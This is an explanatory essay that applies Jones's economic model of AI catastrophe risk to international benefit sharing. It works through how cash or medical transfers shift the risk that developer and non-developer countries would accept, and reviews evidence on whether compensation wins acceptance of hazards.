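# International sharing of AI's benefits and the catastrophic risk that countries would accept

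## Why countries differ in the AI risk they would accept

International AI benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to give other countries some of the gains from artificial intelligence, as money, access to AI systems, or the means to build them. AI companies, governments and United Nations bodies have all called for some form of it, mostly on grounds of fairness and development. Sharing the gains might also bring countries closer to agreement on how much catastrophic risk to accept. A few countries build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, and their firms and governments collect most of the profit. A catastrophe on the scale of human extinction caused by such a system would kill people everywhere, including in countries that had built nothing and earned little. A developer country, one whose firms or government build frontier AI, may therefore accept a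 risk that a non-developer country would refuse.

Few countries develop advanced AI. In January 2025, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues) listed mainly the United States and China, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to join them. The danger is much more widespread. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts found vulnerability to AI risks in nearly every sector it assessed, while the experts assigned primary responsibility for most risks to AI developers and governance bodies. Some of the gains also cross borders, because software is easy to distribute, and Dennis and colleagues note that people in most countries can already use the leading chatbots. It is uncertain how uneven the gains will be, but some of the analyses they cite suggest that rich countries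 will benefit more, or sooner.

### The risk cutoff

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, worked out how large a gamble standard economics would endorse. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published the following year, considers an AI that makes the economy grow much faster but carries a single, immediate chance of killing everyone. The risk cutoff is the highest one-time probability of catastrophe at which a decision-maker still prefers having the AI to not having it. If death counts as zero welfare, then

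**risk cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with successful AI)**

If an AI made life 25% better in total, the cutoff would be a 20% risk of catastrophe, because an 80% chance of the better life is worth as much as the certainty of the old one.

Jones assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it, that 1% of people die each year, and that future welfare is discounted by a further 1% a year. He values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, roughly the American ratio of $250,000 to $40,000. The remaining assumption, which matters most, is the curvature of welfare, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Curvature 1 is log utility, under which each equal percentage rise in consumption adds the same amount of welfare. With curvature above 1, welfare cannot rise past a fixed limit, however rich people become.

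Very near log utility the cutoff is 35%. At curvature 2 it is 4.9%, and at curvature 3 it is 1.9%.

The middle figure uses a curvature of 2. With today's consumption set to 1, a year's welfare is then 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and the 7 comes from the assumed value of a year of life. The total over the whole future, after taking off 2% a year for discounting and mortality together, is 350 − 1/(0.02 + g), where g is the growth rate. This is 325 at 2% growth and about 341.7 at 10%. Growing five times as fast raises this total by only about 5%, and the middle figure is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Even infinite consumption, which Jones calls a singularity, would raise the total only to 350.

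Jones also tries an AI that halves mortality, so that life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years:

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (near log utility) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When utility functions are more curved, longer lives raise the highest risk people would accept far more than any amount of money does. An extra century of life and a chance of early death are both measured in years of life, so the value of a longer life doesn't shrink as people get richer.

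Jones uses these models to illustrate the forces involved, and says that nobody can measure the parameters precisely. Two simplifications probably raise the cutoffs. The model has no option to wait while safety research lowers the danger. It also treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people would consider the extinction risk much worse.

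### Whether later work changes the numbers

Jones has not replaced the table in a later paper. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks how much safety is worth. At the usual American valuation of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones's slides for a July 2025 talk on that paper repeat the older cutoffs imprecisely, giving "2% or less" for curvatures 2 and 3, although the original cutoff for curvature 2 is 4.9%.

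A newer essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), bears on the assumption of 10% growth. Jones argues that "weak links", the tasks that AI cannot yet do, will hold back the large gains until machines can do nearly all of them. The harms could come sooner, since damage to one link can break the whole chain. Jones does not calculate a new cutoff from this, but it can be done with the 2023 equations. If the risk comes at once while growth stays at 2% for twenty years before jumping to 10%, the cutoff at curvature 2 falls from 4.9% to about 2.3%.

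Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similarly cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* with a different model, in which AI can do all economically valuable work and then takes over the main decisions. They find that a benevolent planner may prefer never to build such AI if nobody can reduce the extinction risk to zero. This result reverses only if welfare has no upper limit, the same assumption that separates the top row of Jones's table from the rows below.

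By contrast, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting if only the interests of people already alive count. Those people will all die anyway without some medical revolution, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. His reasoning resembles the mortality columns in Jones's table but goes further. In an opening note to the online version, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that the analysis leaves out the perspective on which reducing existential risk is the goal in itself.

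These cutoffs can be compared with published figures for the risk that people think they face. Jones's 2025 paper cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adopts 15% for a broader class of catastrophe that includes permanent loss of human control. The highest figure is from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that the group's worked example has a 75% chance of irreversible loss of control if development runs at full speed. The group also suggests capping the risk that each company may run, for example at 1% a month. A company that stayed at that cap for a year would run a total risk of about 11%.

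The survey's lower median is almost exactly Jones's cutoff for curvature 2, and a year at the proposed cap would exceed it. If mortality were halved, the same 11% would look acceptable at every curvature in the table. These comparisons are rough, because loss of control and extinction are different events. But the plausible cutoffs and the plausible risks overlap, so it is quite possible for two countries to reach opposite decisions from the same forecast.

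### From one planner to many countries

Jones's model cannot represent countries disagreeing about how much AI risk to accept, because it has a single planner for a world of identical people. Everyone gets the same faster growth and faces the same chance of death, so the number of people cancels out of the equations, which also don't depend on who owns the AI.

Ownership matters when the formula is applied to each country separately. A country whose economy would grow at 2% with or without AI has the same welfare in both cases if its people survive, so its cutoff is zero and it has no reason to accept any chance of catastrophe. A country that gains a little growth through trade and cheap software has a cutoff slightly above zero. The developer country's cutoff can be 4.9% or 35%, depending on curvature.

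Jones remarks that people in the poorest countries would be more willing to gamble with their lives to reach much higher living standards, because extra consumption is worth more to them. By Jones's equations, with the curvature of utility kept at 2 and growth of 10% a year, a country with half the American level of consumption would accept a risk of up to 10%, about twice the American cutoff of 4.9%. It would need growth of only about 3.8% a year to have the same cutoff as the United States. Higher mortality can also raise the cutoff, since people with fewer years ahead have less to lose.

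If offered the same proportional gain, the poorer non-developer countries should be keener on frontier AI than the United States is. They have cause to object because they may not get that gain, so opposition from non-developer countries need not reflect a cautious temperament. Bostrom similarly says in his abstract that giving extra weight to the worse-off makes the best date for superintelligence even earlier, but this holds only if the worse-off receive the benefits.

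A global planner is an imagined decision-maker who counts the welfare of people in every country equally. The planner applies the same formula to everyone's total welfare with and without AI, so the planner's cutoff falls between the highest and lowest national cutoffs. Convergence means that the cutoffs of the developer, the other countries and the global planner move closer together.

The cutoff gives only a yes-or-no answer. Jones has a simpler model for deciding how far to go, in which each further step of AI use adds some growth and some danger. It is best to stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth per step divided by the danger per step. With 10% growth and 1% danger, that ratio is 10, while the value of a year of life starts at 6. Under log utility, it reaches 10 when consumption has risen 55-fold, at a total extinction risk of about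 33%.

A developer country finds its optimum by doing this calculation for its own people alone, while a global planner does it for everybody. Suppose that everyone starts with the same consumption, but that each step adds 10% in the developer country and only 5% on average across the world. The planner's ratio is then 5, which is already below 6, so the planner would not take the first step, whereas the developer would continue until the chance of extinction reached one in three. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the same contrast to a race between two rivals, where a planner for both must count the loss from ruin twice because both would bear it.

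Developers may take more risk than is optimal even for themselves. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a certain market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two causes of excess risk. Each laboratory bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality, and laboratories also compete for commercial leadership. In Gan's model, this competition explains 65% of the excess risk when full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% when full speed carries a 25% chance. The competition would continue even if every country had the same cutoff for acceptable risk.

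### What countries could share, and why

Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe three kinds of benefit sharing. Countries or companies can share the resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data, technical talent and knowledge of training methods. They can share access to finished systems, through applications, lower prices or openly released models. They can also share money from company profits or tax revenue. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal for sharing money, AI firms would promise in advance to give away part of any extreme profits.

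Sharing money, access to AI, and development resources would probably affect the risk cutoff differently. Money raises consumption directly. Access could affect the cutoff more than money if it brought medical advances to countries that would otherwise wait for them, because Jones's figures are highly sensitive to mortality. Development resources might let a country produce its own gains, but they could also enable another country to build dangerous systems, and Dennis and colleagues warn that some forms of sharing could intensify a race.

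They also distinguish three motives for sharing AI's benefits. The first is economic growth and development in poorer countries. The second is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop and regulate technology according to its own needs. The third is geopolitical: winning allies and markets, strengthening collective security, persuading countries to adopt safety standards, and making it less damaging to lose a race. The risk cutoff can test only the safety part of this third motive, because a scheme might do a great deal for growth or self-determination and still leave countries disagreeing as much as before about how much danger to accept.

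The test has to separate the risk that people accept from the risk they face. A transfer, meaning the part of the developer's gain that goes to non-developer countries, can raise the first for people in those countries without lowering the second. The risk they face falls only if the arrangement also changes how developers behave, for instance by making access depend on following safety rules. How far a transfer moves each group's cutoff, the highest risk it would accept, depends on what the developer gives up as well as what the others receive, so the calculation has to include both groups of countries.

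The risk a country would accept also depends on how likely it can reasonably think it is that a promise to share the gains will be kept once they exist. Dennis and colleagues note that developer countries could renege, and that a country which had planned around the benefits might end up more vulnerable than if nobody had promised it anything. The danger arrives with the AI, while most of the money would come later, so a government deciding today can count only the share it expects to receive.

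## How a transfer changes each country's risk cutoff

This example applies Jones's formula to two groups of people, using invented round numbers, to show how much sharing would bring the cutoffs together. The developer country has 1 unit of population, and each person there consumes 1 unit a year. The non-developer countries together have 24 units of population, and each person consumes 0.15 units a year. The developer therefore has 4% of the world's people, about the American share. If 1 unit of consumption is the $40,000 that Jones uses for the United States, people elsewhere consume $6,000 a year.

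Under log utility, a person's yearly welfare is 6 + ln(consumption), where ln is the natural logarithm and the 6 comes from Jones's value for a year of American life. Successful AI raises consumption in the developer country from 1 to 10. It raises consumption elsewhere by 5%, from 0.15 to 0.1575, through trade and cheaper software. Both changes happen at once and last forever, so one year's welfare can represent the whole future. A catastrophe kills everyone, which counts as zero welfare.

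### The cutoffs with and without sharing

Without AI, welfare in the developer country is 6. With successful AI it is 6 + ln(10), or 8.30, so the cutoff is 1 − 6/8.30, about 28%. In the non-developer countries welfare rises only from 4.10 to 4.15, which gives a cutoff of 1.2%. The global planner adds up everyone's welfare and gets 104.5 without AI and 107.9 with it, for a cutoff of 3.2%. This is close to the non-developer cutoff because 24 of every 25 people live in those countries.

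Now let the developer transfer 10% of its gain. The gain is 9 units, so it hands over 0.9 and keeps consumption of 9.1. Each person elsewhere receives 0.0375 and consumes 0.195. The developer's cutoff slips to 27%, while the non-developer countries' cutoff rises to 6% and the planner's to 7.5%. Larger transfers continue the pattern:

| Share of the developer's gain transferred | Developer's cutoff | Non-developer countries' cutoff | Global planner's cutoff |
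|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.7% | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 27.7% | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 26.9% | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| 25% | 25.4% | 11.2% | 12.1% |
| 50% | 22.1% | 16.9% | 17.2% |
| 65% | 19.2% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| 100% | 0% | 23.6% | 22.5% |

With a transfer of about 65%, all three cutoffs are near 19%. Consumption is still far from equal, at 4.15 in the developer country and 0.40 elsewhere. The two groups have the same cutoff when their welfare rises by the same percentage, and here both rise by about 24%. If the developer gave away everything it gained, it would have no reason to accept any risk, while the other countries would accept a risk of almost 24%.

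Most of the convergence comes from the non-developer countries accepting more risk. A 10% transfer closes 5.7 points of the original 26.6-percentage-point gap between them and the developer, and 85% of that comes from the other countries' higher cutoff. Even with a 65% transfer, their cutoff has risen by 18 points and the developer's has fallen by between 8 and 9. The non-developers' cutoff moves more because utility is logarithmic. Reducing a person's consumption in the developer country from 10 units to 9.1 lowers that person's welfare by 0.09 units, while the same money raises the welfare of each of the 24 people who share it by 0.21.

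The planner's cutoff rises for the same reason. An AI whose proceeds reach everyone is worth more to the world than one that enriches a single country, so the planner would accept a higher risk to get it. The developer would have to give away about 98% of its gain to lower its own cutoff to 3.2%, the level a global planner would have chosen before any sharing. By then, the planner would accept a risk of more than 22%.

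### The danger stays the same

None of these transfers makes the AI safer. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 5%. Without sharing, the developer wants to go ahead, but the planner and the non-developer countries object. After a 10% transfer, everyone agrees to go ahead, though the chance of catastrophe is still 5%. If the other countries had no way to stop the project, they face the same danger as before but receive more of the benefits. The transfer raises the danger they face from zero to 5% if they could have stopped it.

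In this example, accepting the risk in exchange for a transfer may still be a good bargain. At a 5% risk, expected world welfare is about 107.3 with a 10% transfer, compared with 104.5 without AI and 102.5 with unshared AI.

Even without safety rules attached, a transfer can reduce the danger by making the developer refuse a project that it would otherwise have pursued. With a 10% transfer, this happens only if the true risk is between 26.9% and 27.7%. With a 65% transfer, the range is about 19% to 28%, which is wide enough to matter if the risk really is that high.

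The developer would also have to base its decision on the welfare of its whole population, and Growiec and Prettner doubt that anyone will. They expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the choice, people whose careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk and who may feel that competitors leave them no alternative. A transfer out of the national budget would barely change such a person's own gain or, therefore, their risk cutoff.

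### Leaks, losses and larger booms

The example assumes that everything the developer gives up reaches the other countries. If half of each transfer were lost to administration, corruption or badly designed taxes, a 10% transfer would raise the non-developer countries' cutoff to 3.8% instead of 6%. The cutoffs would meet near 15%, when the developer gave up about 80% of its gain.

A large enough boom can outweigh such losses. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models government transfers to people displaced by AI and finds that even a very wasteful scheme can turn a 50% loss of consumption into a 250% gain if the economy has grown enough. In the two-group example, if AI raised the developer's consumption a hundredfold instead of tenfold, a 10% transfer would raise the other countries' cutoff to about 25%, or 18% if half the money were lost. But everyone would also accept more risk, and the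 two groups' cutoffs would meet near 40% if the developer shared about half its gain.

The risk that non-developer countries would accept also depends on how AI affects their consumption without any transfer. If trade and cheap software raised their consumption by 50% instead of 5%, they would already accept a 9% risk. If AI reduced their consumption by 5%, for example by replacing their exports, they would object even to a perfectly safe system, and the developer would have to hand over 2% of its gain to leave them no worse off. If AI halved their consumption, the developer would have to hand over 20%. When AI reduces their consumption, a transfer must therefore make up that loss before they would accept any risk.

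### Discounting for credibility

The analysis so far assumes that recipients are certain to be paid, but in practice they have only a promise. The promise's credibility is the probability that recipients can reasonably assign to being paid once the AI has succeeded. Their expected welfare is the average of their welfare with and without the transfer, weighted by credibility.

With the 65% transfer, welfare in the non-developer countries is 5.09. If the developer breaks its promise to make the transfer, their welfare is 4.15. Recipients who see a 50% chance that the developer will keep its promise expect welfare of 4.62, so their cutoff is 1 − 4.10/4.62, or about 11%, instead of the 19% it would be if they were certain of the transfer. If they see only a 20% chance, their cutoff is about 5%.

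A 65% transfer that recipients think has a 50% chance of being paid moves their cutoff exactly as far as a guaranteed 25% transfer. If they give it a 20% chance, it moves the cutoff less than a guaranteed 10% transfer. Doubt reduces the effect by more than simple multiplication would suggest, because poor recipients lose more from being paid nothing than they gain from being paid double. Half of 65% is 32.5%, and a guaranteed transfer of that size would give a cutoff of 13%. A developer that wants to move other countries' cutoffs may therefore do better to make its commitment harder to escape, even if that means promising less.

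The developer's cutoff depends on what it expects to pay, and it knows its intentions better than anyone else. If it also puts the chance of payment at 50%, its cutoff is about 24%, more than twice the recipients' 11%. If it privately intends to pay nothing, its cutoff stays at 28%.

Recipients could also trust the promise too much, so it has to be reliable as well as believed. If they are certain of receiving the 65% transfer when the real chance is 20%, they would accept a risk of up to 19% when only 5% is justified. An unreliable promise could do more harm than no promise, because recipients would drop their objections for a transfer that probably won't come.

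### What a year of life is worth in a poorer country

All the cutoffs above depend on an assumption about how much people with different incomes have to lose. Under log utility, a person's yearly welfare numerically equals the value of a year of their life, measured in years of their own consumption. This value is 6 in the developer country and 4.1 in the others.

Economists have some evidence on whether 4.1 is reasonable. They usually measure the value per statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their own risk of dying. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) reports that the values American agencies use imply that an average person would pay somewhat less than $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. In a poor country that sum could be most of a year's income, so the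 value has to fall with income. The income elasticity measures how fast it falls. At an elasticity of 1, the value falls in proportion to income, and a year of life is worth the same multiple of consumption in every country. Above 1, the multiple is smaller in poorer countries.

According to Robinson and colleagues, recent reviews generally recommend an income elasticity between 1.0 and 1.2 for lower-income countries. At 1.2, people with 15% of American consumption would value a year of life at 6 × 0.15^0.2, or 4.1 times their own consumption, which is the figure used in the example. At 1.0, they would value it at six times their own consumption, as Americans do. With an elasticity of 1.0, the cutoffs meet near 15.5% instead of 19%, and the developer has to transfer about 78% of its gain. The transfer is larger because the non-developer countries have more to lose and so need more compensation.

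The elasticity could be lower still. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) estimates it at about 1.0 for lower-income nations, but the overall average drops to between 0.65 and 0.80 with controls for other differences between studies. At an elasticity of 0.8, the cutoffs would meet near 12%, at a transfer of 86%.

The evidence behind all of these figures is thin. Robinson and colleagues found only 26 studies covering the 172 countries that had been low- or middle-income at some point in the previous 20 years, and several of the studies had serious limitations. Even the starting figure for rich countries is uncertain. American agencies value a statistical life at about 160 times national income per head, whereas the estimate used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is 98 times. Reducing Jones's 6 in the same proportion gives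 3.7, which raises the developer's cutoff without sharing from 28% to about 38%.

### Why greater curvature seems to reverse the result

Jones's preferred cases have more curvature than log utility. At curvature 2, yearly welfare on his American scale is 7 − 1/consumption. In the developer country, where consumption rises tenfold, welfare rises from 6 to 6.9, so the cutoff is a 13% risk of extinction. In the non-developer countries, where consumption rises 5%, welfare rises from 0.33 to 0.65, so the cutoff is about 49%. The argument for sharing would then fail, because the non-developer countries would apparently already accept a much higher risk than the developer.

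This happens because the formula places a very low value on poorer people's lives. At curvature 2, a year of life is worth 7 × consumption − 1, measured in years of the person's own consumption, with American consumption set to 1. For an American, that is 6. At consumption of 0.15, it is 0.05, or about $300 for a year in which the person consumes $6,000. At 0.143 it reaches zero, and anyone poorer would count as better off dead. The non-developer countries are just above that level, so under this formula a 5% rise in consumption almost doubles their welfare and would justify accepting nearly any danger.

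Jones cites an argument by the economist Sherwin Rosen that rules out a value this low. A year of life can't be worth less than the consumption in it, because people would give up all of that consumption to be alive to consume it. Published estimates are also much higher. Jones gets the American value of a year by spreading $10 million over 40 remaining years. At $300 a year, those 40 years would be worth $12,000. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) gives an average value of a life of $107,000 in low-income countries and $420,000 in lower-middle-income ones, and its lowest figure for any of 189 countries is $45,000. Between $40,000 and $6,000 of consumption, the curvature-2 formula implies an income elasticity of about 3.5, roughly three times what the reviews recommend.

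The repair is to keep curvature 2 but measure consumption relative to each group's own starting level, so that a year of life is worth six times a person's own consumption in both groups. The cutoffs without sharing are then 13% for the developer and 0.8% for the others, and they meet near 10% at a transfer of 78%. The original ordering returns. The table sets the variants side by side:

| Assumption | Developer's cutoff, no sharing | Non-developer countries' cutoff, no sharing | Transfer at which they meet | Cutoff where they meet |
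|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility, as in the main example | 28% | 1.2% | 65% | 19% |
| Log utility, half of each transfer lost | 28% | 1.2% | 80% | 15% |
| Log utility, a year worth six times own consumption | 28% | 0.8% | 78% | 15.5% |
| Log utility, income elasticity of 0.8 | 28% | 0.6% | 86% | 12% |
| Curvature 2, a year worth six times own consumption | 13% | 0.8% | 78% | 10% |
| Curvature 2, American scale for everyone | 13% | 49% | None: sharing widens the gap | None |

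The reversed ordering reflects a real effect, even though the 49% figure is an artefact. Bostrom argues that people who are poor, old or sick have less to lose and more to gain from superintelligence, and so should want it sooner than comfortable people do. He says he sets aside the possibility that citizens of the leading country benefit more than others, which is the case that matters for sharing. The main example includes a mild form of his effect, because the non-developer countries reach a 19% cutoff when their consumption has risen 2.7-fold, while the developer needs a fourfold rise.

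Valuing lives too highly causes the opposite distortion. Growiec and Prettner set welfare to zero at a minimum subsistence level, explaining that welfare must not fall below zero when death counts as zero. With growth of 30% a year and a 3% discount rate, their planner would accept a 45% risk under log utility but only about 0.28% at curvature 1.5. These results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times their subsistence level. At curvature 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones. When life is valued that highly, extra money can raise the risk that any country would accept by very little.

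The required share and the point where the cutoffs meet therefore remain uncertain, but under any reasonable value of life the developer would have to give up most of its gain for them to meet. Partial sharing still helps, since in the main example the first 10% multiplies the non-developer countries' cutoff by five. These figures assume that people weigh money against danger in the way the formula describes, and whether real people respond to payment this way is an empirical question.

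### Sharing medicine instead of money

When utility is strongly curved, there is a limit to how far cash can raise a country's risk cutoff. At curvature 2, even infinite consumption raises Jones's cutoff only to 7.1%. A developer country that had both 10% growth and halved mortality would accept a 29% risk, but if it kept the medicine to itself, it could not pay other countries enough to accept that risk too.

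Sharing the medicine works much better. Jones's table doesn't include a country that gets longer lives but no faster growth, but his equations give the answer:

| Curvature | 10% growth, mortality unchanged | Mortality halved, growth still 2% | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (near log utility) | 35.0% | 28.3% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25.4% | 26.5% |

At curvature 2, a non-developer country that received the medicine but no money would have a cutoff of about 26%, only three points below the developer's. Without either benefit, its cutoff would be zero. At curvature 3, the medicine alone would leave it about one point below the developer. Near log utility, the medicine closes only half of the gap because extra money loses value more slowly as a country gets richer, so cash would still matter a lot.

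Smaller medical advances also raise the cutoff substantially. At curvature 2, cutting the death rate by a tenth, with growth unchanged, gives a cutoff of 5.2%, slightly higher than the cutoff from a fivefold increase in economic growth. Countries with shorter life expectancies would gain most. In a country where 1.5% of people die each year instead of 1%, life expectancy is about 67, and halving mortality gives a cutoff of 31%. Bostrom notes that life expectancy in the richest and poorest nations can differ by more than 25 years.

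Doubt and delay reduce these figures, as they do for cash. If recipients think there is a 50% chance that the promised medicine will arrive, the cutoff is about 15%. If the medicine were certain to arrive but took twenty years, the cutoff would be 19%. A twenty-year delay therefore leaves about three-quarters of the medicine's effect, but less than half of the effect of faster growth.

The size of the mortality effect depends on whose lives count. Jones's planner adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, and Jones keeps the birth rate fixed when mortality falls, so halving mortality also makes the population grow faster. He argues that this faster growth isn't essential, because with a constant number of births and no discounting, doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50%. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) tried several other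 ways of counting people, with population growth rising from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk was 30% in the original model and ranged from 8% to 52% in the variants.

Bostrom's simplest model avoids the problem by counting only people already alive. With no discounting and no change in the quality of life, the cutoff is 1 minus the ratio of remaining life expectancy without AI to remaining life expectancy with it. Longer lives have a large effect on this cutoff even without counting the extra people. If AI extended average remaining life from 40 years to 60, people would rationally accept up to a one-in-three chance of catastrophe.

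The developer country also gives up less by sharing medicine than by sharing cash. Once a treatment has been found, other countries can use it without shortening anyone's life in the developer country. The developer may lose some patent revenue, and somebody has to pay for manufacturing and clinics, but it keeps its own longer lives and most of its growth. Medicine is therefore easier to give away, and sharing it hardly lowers the developer's cutoff. The cutoffs converge almost entirely because other countries accept more risk. At curvature 2, only the developer would accept a project with a 20% chance of killing everyone if medicine were not shared, but every country would accept it if medicine were shared.

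## Whether payment makes people accept a danger

The cutoff calculation counts a payment purely as a gain, so a country that receives more should accept more danger. The best-known evidence against this comes from Wolfenschiessen, a village in the Swiss canton of Nidwalden that was a candidate site for a nuclear waste repository in 1993. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 residents whether they would accept the repository, and 50.8% said yes. They then asked the same people again, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to pay every resident of the host community a yearly sum. Support fell to 24.6%.

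Their paper, *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), gives the opening offers as $2,175, $4,350 or $6,525 per person per year. The amount made no significant difference to whether people accepted. The interviewers then raised the offer to as much as $8,700 for everyone who had refused, and only one person changed their mind. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about the research, mentions a second sample of 206 people, in which support fell from 41.0% to 27.4%.

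Frey and Oberholzer-Gee attribute the fall to a weakened sense of civic duty. Switzerland had to put its waste somewhere, and many residents were willing to take it for the country's sake. But people who would take the waste out of duty might refuse to take it for money. Economists call this crowding out, because the payment weakens motives that people already had. The two economists also checked whether the money had made the repository look more dangerous, but only 6% of respondents saw a link between the size of the payment and the level of risk.

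Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, restate the model behind this explanation. A resident chooses a level of support, s, that maximises

**p(s) × (b − e + r) + m(s, r) − c(s)**

Here p is the chance that the project goes ahead, b is the resident's benefit from it, e is the harm, r is the payment, c is the effort of supporting the project, and m is the satisfaction of helping to solve a national problem. A higher payment raises support by making the project more worth having, but it may also reduce the satisfaction of supporting it. Support falls if the loss of satisfaction has the larger effect. Jones's formula has no term corresponding to m.

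### What other studies found

The Swiss residents answered twice in a fixed order, which may have exaggerated the drop. Someone who had just agreed out of duty might refuse the money to avoid looking as if they could be bought. Simora and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning about 6,600 German households at random to different offers and asking each household once how it would vote in a referendum on new overhead power lines in its neighbourhood. Without payment, 66.8% said yes. With an offer of €100, €250 or €500 a year to the household, 62.6% did. When the same sums went to the community, which had to spend them on conservation, 65.5% said yes, which was not statistically different from the result without payment.

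Support again fell when payment was offered, but by 4 percentage points instead of 26. Only the two smaller household offers lowered support significantly, which might mean that crowding out fades once the sum is large enough. When Simora and colleagues left out urban households, which are unlikely to get new power lines nearby, no offer had a significant effect. The German data therefore give good reason to doubt that modest payments help, but weaker reason to think they do harm.

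They also suggest a different mechanism, in which the offer itself makes people suspect harm. Among people who voted no after an offer, 37% said they had taken the compensation as a sign of bad consequences, while only 10% said the offer was too low. The Swiss survey found much less suspicion, although its questions were not the same.

Whether payment makes people accept a danger depends heavily on the kind of hazard. In *The role of compensation in siting hazardous facilities*, Kunreuther and Easterling (1996) conclude from the evidence that payment can win acceptance for landfills and prisons but has serious limits for anything the public considers especially risky or of doubtful legitimacy, such as nuclear waste. *Public Attitudes Toward Siting a High‐Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* surveyed 1,001 residents of the state and found that rebates of $1,000, $3,000 or $5,000 a year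 for 20 years did not significantly reduce opposition. Residents' willingness to accept the repository depended on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was, which depended partly on whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely. An AI that might kill everyone is much more like a nuclear waste repository than a landfill.

Some research on nuclear waste has found the opposite. Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2022), in *Nuclear waste in my backyard*, ran a randomised experiment in which the prospect of a nearby repository made people less willing to accept nuclear power. They attribute part of this to free riding, since people wanted the electricity but wanted somebody else to live with the waste. Economic incentives reduced the free riding. Swiss attitudes to payment don't look uniformly hostile either. In a gfs.bern poll, *Proposed deep repository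 for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, 71% agreed with rewarding the host region as long as the reward was not excessive. Most respondents live outside the region, though, so they were approving a payment to other people.

The form of the payment may explain some of the disagreement. Researchers at Leiden University tested compensation for communities near proposed underground stores of carbon dioxide, which had already met fierce local opposition in the Netherlands. *Community compensation for hosting a CCS site* (ter Mors, 2014) reports that people preferred a compensation fund or help for the local economy to cash for each household. They also disliked a lump sum for the local council, but reacted better if the council would spend it on safety elsewhere in town, such as a traffic light at a dangerous crossroads, so that the payment, like the risk, concerned safety.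 Leiden University's *Host community compensation*, a summary of the same programme, concludes that money can work under certain conditions, and that people also consider whether the procedure is fair and the payer trustworthy.

The traffic light example gives a second reason to share medicine instead of cash. Medicine lengthens lives, so it would compensate people for a danger to their lives with a benefit of the same kind. No one has tested whether people would see it that way when the danger is extinction.

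### From villages to states

Payment can crowd out a motive for accepting a danger only if people already have one. Half of Wolfenschiessen's residents were willing to take Switzerland's waste unpaid because they felt a duty to their country. A non-developer country has no such duty to an American or Chinese company, and in the two-group example it would accept hardly any risk before a transfer. An offer of payment would therefore destroy little goodwill, so the Swiss result probably overstates how badly the country would react.

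The warning effect seems more likely to apply to sharing AI's benefits. A developer knows more about its own systems than anyone else, so other governments could reasonably read a very generous offer as a sign that it privately expects trouble. They could test this by asking for the safety evidence along with the money. If the developer made a standing promise before it knew how dangerous its systems would be, the offer would reveal less about the danger it expects.

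Governments also bargain differently from individual residents, because they routinely trade concessions and need revenue. Norwegian municipalities can agree to host wind farms, and the University of Oslo's *Why some municipalities accept windpower farms* describes tax revenue, jobs and local business as the chief motives of those that did. But a wind farm is a mild burden, and if a government accepted money for a risk of extinction, its voters might still call the money a bribe.

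The payments in these studies were also not comparable in size to the 65% transfer in the two-group example, which raises consumption in the non-developer countries to about 2.7 times its starting level. The studies measured how many people said yes to a particular project rather than what probability of disaster people would tolerate, so their results cannot be converted into a risk cutoff.

The biggest difference is that a village can keep out a repository by refusing it, while a country that turns down a share of AI profits may face the same danger without the money, because the developer doesn't need its permission. Most of the siting research is about how much people must be paid to give permission. A transfer to a country that cannot refuse the risk is compensation for a danger imposed by others, and has to be justified on grounds other than consent.

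### Paying before the harm, or after it

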